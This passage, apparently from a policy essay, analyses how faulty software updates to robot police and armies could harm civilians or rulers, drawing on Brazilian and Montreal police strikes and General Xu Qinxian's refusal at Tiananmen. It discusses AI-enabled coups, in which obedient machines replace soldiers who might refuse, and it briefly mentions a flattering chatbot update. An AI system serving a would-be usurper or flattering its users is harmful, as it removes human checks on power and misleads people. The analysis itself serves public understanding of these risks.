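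Much also depends on who decides whether a change is big enough to need a new safety review. In September 2026 Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same use unless a "material change" had created a new risk, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports. He also told officials to give interim approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. That is sensible when several services would otherwise review the same system one after another. But an engineer could easily have judged that the Jeep update or CrowdStrike's July file was not a material change.

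Certification can also require the fast update channel that carries the risk. Under the directive, officials must verify before fielding that developers can reprogram an autonomous weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Patriot battery at Dhahran shows why this is a good requirement, but the same channel can deliver a faulty update quickly.

#### Recovery by hand

If remote control fails, people can still go out and switch off the units, much as technicians dealt with most of the affected Airbus jets in a weekend.

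The Airbus technicians already worked for the airlines, and the aircraft were parked in known places. Suppose instead that 250 technicians have to find and disable 10,000 security robots, at 15 minutes each. The work would take 10 hours. If the robots are still wrongfully harming 100 people an hour in total when the work begins, and that number falls steadily as the technicians switch them off, they would harm about 500 more people before the last one stopped. The technicians would also have to walk up to armed machines that were already misidentifying people.

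Stopped units are much safer to approach, so manual recovery works better for omission failures. It can still be slow, as when crews spent a night towing in the US Navy's idle drone boats.

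## Who would be harmed, rulers or civilians

Suppose a ruler has replaced almost all his police and soldiers with 10,000 robots and drones that get their software from one supplier, and the supplier accidentally sends out a faulty update. The update might stop every unit, make every unit quicker to use force, or change whose orders the units accept. A stop might seem to help the ruler's opponents, because soldiers have sometimes deliberately refused to act and the fault would have the same effect.

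### A general who refused

In May 1989 China's leaders decided to use the army against pro-democracy protests in Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Group Army, refused to sign the orders sending his troops into the capital, according to NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General’s Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders*. He was in charge of 15,000 of the troops chosen to impose martial law, and he spent five years in prison for refusing, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*.

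A six-hour video of Xu's secret trial appeared online in November 2025. In it, he told the court that the students were mixed in with the general public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Firstpost's *Trial video of Chinese general who refused to kill youths* says he based his refusal on conscience and professional judgement.

The army entered Beijing without Xu about two weeks after the leaders declared martial law, and opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June. His refusal removed only one commander from a very large army. He had risen to lead an elite force by carrying out orders, but he objected to this particular one.

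Even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power, according to the online summary of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper about how a small group could use AI to seize power. The paper warns that machines could remove this check, because drones and robots that fully replaced soldiers could obey a single person or a small group.

Occasional software failures would be a poor substitute for soldiers who refuse orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a force receives 1,000 orders a year, 10 of them to shoot at peaceful crowds. Human soldiers refuse three of those 10 and one of the other 990, so three of their four refusals prevent a shooting. If a robot force also failed to carry out four orders a year, but at random, it would block an order to shoot at a crowd only about once in 25 years (10 × 4/1,000 = 0.04 a year). Its other failures would affect work such as traffic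 duty, border patrols and emergency calls.

If a failure did coincide with such an order, though, it could obstruct the order more than Xu's refusal did. China's leaders still had an army to send after he refused, but a fault that disabled every robot would leave a ruler without one.

### Every unit stops

A shutdown of automated police or soldiers would weaken a ruler only if it lasted long enough, his opponents could use it without warning, and he had no human police or soldiers left.

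Past failures have lasted from hours to months. Starlink's outage in July 2025 lasted two and a half hours, and if robots stopped for that long at night, most people in a capital could be asleep the whole time. The CrowdStrike outage lasted nearly eleven days because people had to repair computers by hand. But the ruler would not need his whole fleet back. If 250 technicians could each restart a robot in 15 minutes, they would have 500 working within half an hour, and he would send the technicians to the robots around his palace first.

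The ruler would have to wait longer if nobody knew how to repair the fault. He would also be relying on people again, and a few hundred technicians could deliberately work slowly, as some South Korean soldiers did when President Yoon declared martial law. If the supplier could send a repair remotely, the ruler would need only a handful of technicians, or none under his direct command.

An accidental shutdown would give a ruler's opponents no notice. If a one-day shutdown happened on a random day in a year with large protests on 10 days, the chance of it falling on one of those days would be 10/365, or about 3 percent. The chance would be higher if the protest itself triggered the fault. The US Navy's drone boats strained their Starlink connection when many ran at once, and a ruler who sent every robot against a crowd might put more load on his system than any test had.

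The opponents would also need to realise that the robots had stopped working, and a crashed robot may look much like one standing guard. The first people to check would be taking a serious risk.

If a faulty update stopped a ruler's automated police and army, 1,000 armed human guards would be a weak force by his usual standards but a strong one against an unarmed crowd. The failure would threaten him most if he had automated everything, but then the public would also have nobody to call for help.

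### When police stopped work

Police strikes are the closest evidence of what civilians might face if an automated force stopped. On Friday 3 February 2017, eight wives of police officers blocked the gate of a police post in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo to demand better pay for their husbands. The men belonged to the Military Police, the uniformed force that patrols the streets, and could not legally strike. By Saturday relatives had blocked barracks across the state, and officers said they could not leave without using force against their families.

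*Greves policiais* (Bachett and Caruso, 2025) reports police union figures of eight homicides on Saturday, 17 on Sunday and 43 on Monday. Looters emptied shops. Schools and clinics closed, and buses stopped running. The army began patrolling on Monday, but there were 17 more homicides on Tuesday, 12 on Wednesday and 16 on Thursday, for a total of 113 in six days.

Bachett and Caruso put the usual number at six a day, which looks too high. The state recorded 1,178 homicides in 2016, or about 3.2 a day, according to Guadalupe (2018) in *Boletim de Informações Criminais*. MPF's *Sinopse de Notícias* (2017), a press digest from Brazil's federal prosecutors, cites a newspaper report that the 113 deaths exceeded the monthly average for the first half of 2016. At six a day, that average would have been about 180. On the official figures, Monday's total was about 13 times the usual level, not seven.

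The strike lasted 22 days, with a complete stoppage for nine of them by Souza's count in *Public security in a violent country*. Counts of the dead for the whole period range from 210 to 224. At the 2016 rate, about 70 people would have died in 22 days, so the strike may have led to 140 to 150 extra deaths. With a baseline of six deaths a day, the estimate would be 80 to 90.

The homicide counts are uncertain. In the state capital, Vitória, a newspaper reported about 30 homicides but a prosecutors' task force identified only 13 victims, according to *Perfil das vítimas dos homicidios praticados na paralisação da Polícia Militar 02/2017*. Official figures in Instituto Jones dos Santos Neves' *Boletim de Informações Criminais* (2022) still show a jump, with 11.8 violent deaths per 100,000 people in the first quarter of 2017 and 8.4 in the second. Part of that difference is seasonal, since the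 first quarter was also worse than the second in each of the next few years.

#### Who died

According to police union figures reported by Dolzan (2017), 85 of the 149 people killed by 15 February were men from the poor outskirts of the Vitória area. Eleven of the dead were under 18.

Soldiers concentrated on wealthy neighbourhoods and tourist areas. Richer residents also hired private guards, some of whom were serving military police officers, according to people Bachett and Caruso interviewed. A community leader said that in some poor districts the only policing came from drug traffickers or from militias of current and former state agents. The governor, whom many people blamed for refusing to negotiate, was still in office a year later.

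#### Other strikes

Mancha (2022), in *When the State steps down*, studied 29 Military Police strikes in Brazil between 2000 and 2019. He compared daily deaths in states with and without a strike and found that homicides rose by about 45 percent during strikes, or nearly three extra deaths a day. The average strike lasted eight days, so this amounts to about 23 extra deaths per strike. The rise reached 65 percent on the second and third days. Road deaths did not increase, which makes it more likely that the missing patrols were responsible. Homicides also did not rise measurably during 194 strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes but do not patrol.

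Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, examined the 2020 police strike in the state of Ceará. He used weekly figures going back to 2015 to predict how many homicides there would have been without the strike. The actual number was 110 to 250 percent higher than predicted, although the strike cut the police presence by only about half. That estimate of police presence is based on the police associations' figure for how many officers took part, which the state did not confirm.

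American police strikes had much milder effects. *Police Strikes and Conventional Crime* (Pfuhl, 1983) found little sign that strikes in 11 cities increased reported burglary, robbery and theft. Some victims may not have reported crimes while the police were away, which would hide part of any rise. *The Week Without Police* (Untapped Cities, 2020) reports no apparent increase in crime during a five-day strike in New York in 1971, and quotes a resident who said at the time that the police worried them when they were working.

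Mancha attributes the Brazilian deaths to gangs attacking each other when they no longer expect the police to intervene. Each gang fears the other will strike first, so neither can safely wait. In districts of Fortaleza that gangs were fighting over, about 70 percent of those killed in the first days of the 2020 strike were suspected gang members. He identified them partly from the victims' court records, so he may have counted some people who had left crime or never belonged to a gang. But the theory would explain why New York stayed calm and Fortaleza did not.

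A city can also break down within hours, as Montreal did on 7 October 1969, when its police left work to discuss a strike. The morning shift should have begun at 8 am, and the first bank robbery came by 11:20 am, according to Time's *City Without Cops*. A press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, recorded at least 19 hold-ups and 10 bank robberies within a few hours. That evening taxi drivers led a crowd to attack the garage of a limousine company that had the exclusive right to serve the airport.

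During Montreal's 1969 police strike, about 16 hours of disorder left a police officer dead and about 30 people injured, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot*. The Quebec government called in provincial police and the army and ordered the strikers back to work.

The taxi drivers could act the same day because they already had a grievance, a target and ties to one another. Frank dates their quarrel with the company to 1968–69. In Espírito Santo, most middle-class residents carried on as normal for the first two days. Bachett and Caruso argue that people need time to realise that nobody will answer their calls. If an automated force stopped, organised groups, whether gangs or opposition movements, would probably gain most from the first hours, while ordinary citizens might need days to react.

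#### How a strike differs from a software stop

A police strike is probably more dangerous in some ways than a shutdown of police robots would be. Strikers choose when to stop work, and in Brazil they often do so just before carnival, when cities most need police. They also stand to gain from public fear. Residents of Espírito Santo suspected that police officers linked to the strike were involved in some of the killings, whereas robots that had stopped could not take part in the violence.

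A software stop could also be much shorter than a police strike. If homicides in Brazil rise most on the second and third days of a strike, a stop of two or three hours might lead to few deaths, although bank robberies in Montreal began within hours.

In another way strikes understate the danger, because other people remained available, whereas a state whose army used the same software as its police would have no reserve. During the strike in Espírito Santo, about 500 Military Police officers stayed on duty, and the federal government had sent 3,000 troops within a week. Even with soldiers on the streets, killings on the following three days were about four to five times the 2016 average. They fell to the normal level only after more than 1,000 police had returned.

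A repressive state's police may also be more violent than Brazil's. If the robots kill and detain many people, a stop would save some of their victims. Mancha's count includes deaths that officials classed as police killings, so his 45 percent increase already accounts for any officially recorded fall in those. In Brazil, therefore, the rise in killings by others was larger than any such fall. In a country with few armed gangs and a very violent police force, a stop could reduce killings overall.

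### Every unit becomes quicker to use force

Suppose each robot gives every person it sees a danger score from 0 to 100 and uses force if the score is above 90. If one harmless person in 10,000 scores above 90, and the robots together score a million harmless people a day, they attack 100 of them. If one in 1,000 scores above 80, an update that accidentally lowers the limit from 90 to 80 raises this to 1,000 a day.

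The robots would also stop more real attackers, so officials could mistake the change for an improvement, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of ChatGPT. People at checkpoints, at protests and in heavily patrolled districts would be most likely to suffer, because they would meet the robots most often.

The ruler would not be entirely safe. His ministers, drivers and cooks would pass armed robots every day, and their danger scores could be wrong too. He could put their names on a protected list, but the list could also fail.

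A ruler might also suffer politically if his robots fired on a market or a rally of his own supporters, because people who had tolerated him might turn against him. But that would matter only if he still needed them, and Forethought worries that machines would make a ruler less dependent on others. China's leaders stayed in power after having civilians shot in 1989.

Correcting the fault would require someone to notice it and dare to report it. During the strike in Espírito Santo, the president of the civil police union said that officers had received a "veiled order" to stop updating and releasing crime figures. The state government did not respond to the claim. This happened under an elected government, in a country with a free press. Under a dictatorship, headquarters might be the only place with figures for the whole force, and its staff might be afraid to show them to anyone.

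Some soldiers who receive too permissive an order will hold their fire anyway, but robots with the same wrong limit would all apply it.

### Every unit accepts the wrong orders

An automated force needs some way to tell who may command it, such as a list of officials and the orders each can give. A supplier or ministry would have to update this data whenever an official was promoted or dismissed. The results of a mistake would depend on which names it added or removed.

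An update might restore an old list of who may give orders, as xAI accidentally restored Grok's old instructions. A general the ruler had dismissed could then command every unit, perhaps without knowing it. The error might protect people if he had been dismissed for refusing to shoot protesters, but it would endanger them if he had been dismissed for brutality.

The update might instead leave blank the list of people allowed to command the robots. If the robots were designed to stop when they had no authorised commander, this would be another omission failure. If they were designed to continue with their last order, the result could be much worse. Suppose they were enforcing a curfew that an official was supposed to end at 6 am. They would reject the official's message and go on detaining people on their way to work, so the ruler's loss of control would harm civilians.

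The ruler could also gain from a faulty update. If the law lets a court order the robots to stand down, an update could accidentally remove the court from the list of authorities they obey. Nothing would seem wrong until the court tried to use its power. Forethought warns that a head of state could press for military AI that puts his commands first despite legal limits. An accident could produce the same result, and he would have little reason to correct it.

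An update that reached only some units could be more dangerous. Robots that were offline during the update would still recognise the old commander while the others recognised a new one. If the two commanders disagreed, parts of the same force could fight each other in the streets. Human soldiers can also divide, but they can talk to the other side, wait to see what happens or go home.

### What each view needs

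For a software failure to protect people from a tyrant, it has to stop the robots rather than leave them attacking people. It has to happen while he is using them against the public, and last until his opponents have organised. The tyrant must have no loyal guards or foreign troops to call on, and the public must be in more danger from the robots than from anyone the robots were holding back. Each of these conditions is possible, but all of them would have to hold at once.

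The opposite view, that failures endanger civilians, can be true in more than one way. If the robots keep working but do the wrong thing, civilians are in danger for as long as the fault lasts. If the robots stop, civilians are in danger only if armed groups are ready to take advantage or people have no other protection. The strikes in New York and the other American cities are good evidence that a stoppage does not always endanger civilians, at least where some other protection remains.

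A single well-timed stop could still end a ruler's hold on power, whereas refusals by several generals might fail. But people living under him could not plan around a stop, because it might come at the wrong time or never.

A ruler would have more reason to repair some faults than others. A fault that stopped the robots would threaten him directly, so he would want it fixed at once and would probably hire more human guards or buy robots from a second supplier. A fault that made the robots harsher towards people he already saw as enemies would be less urgent. He might never fix one that removed a court from the list of those who could command them. After several years of faulty updates, he would have repaired the faults that limited his power, but some that harmed civilians could remain.
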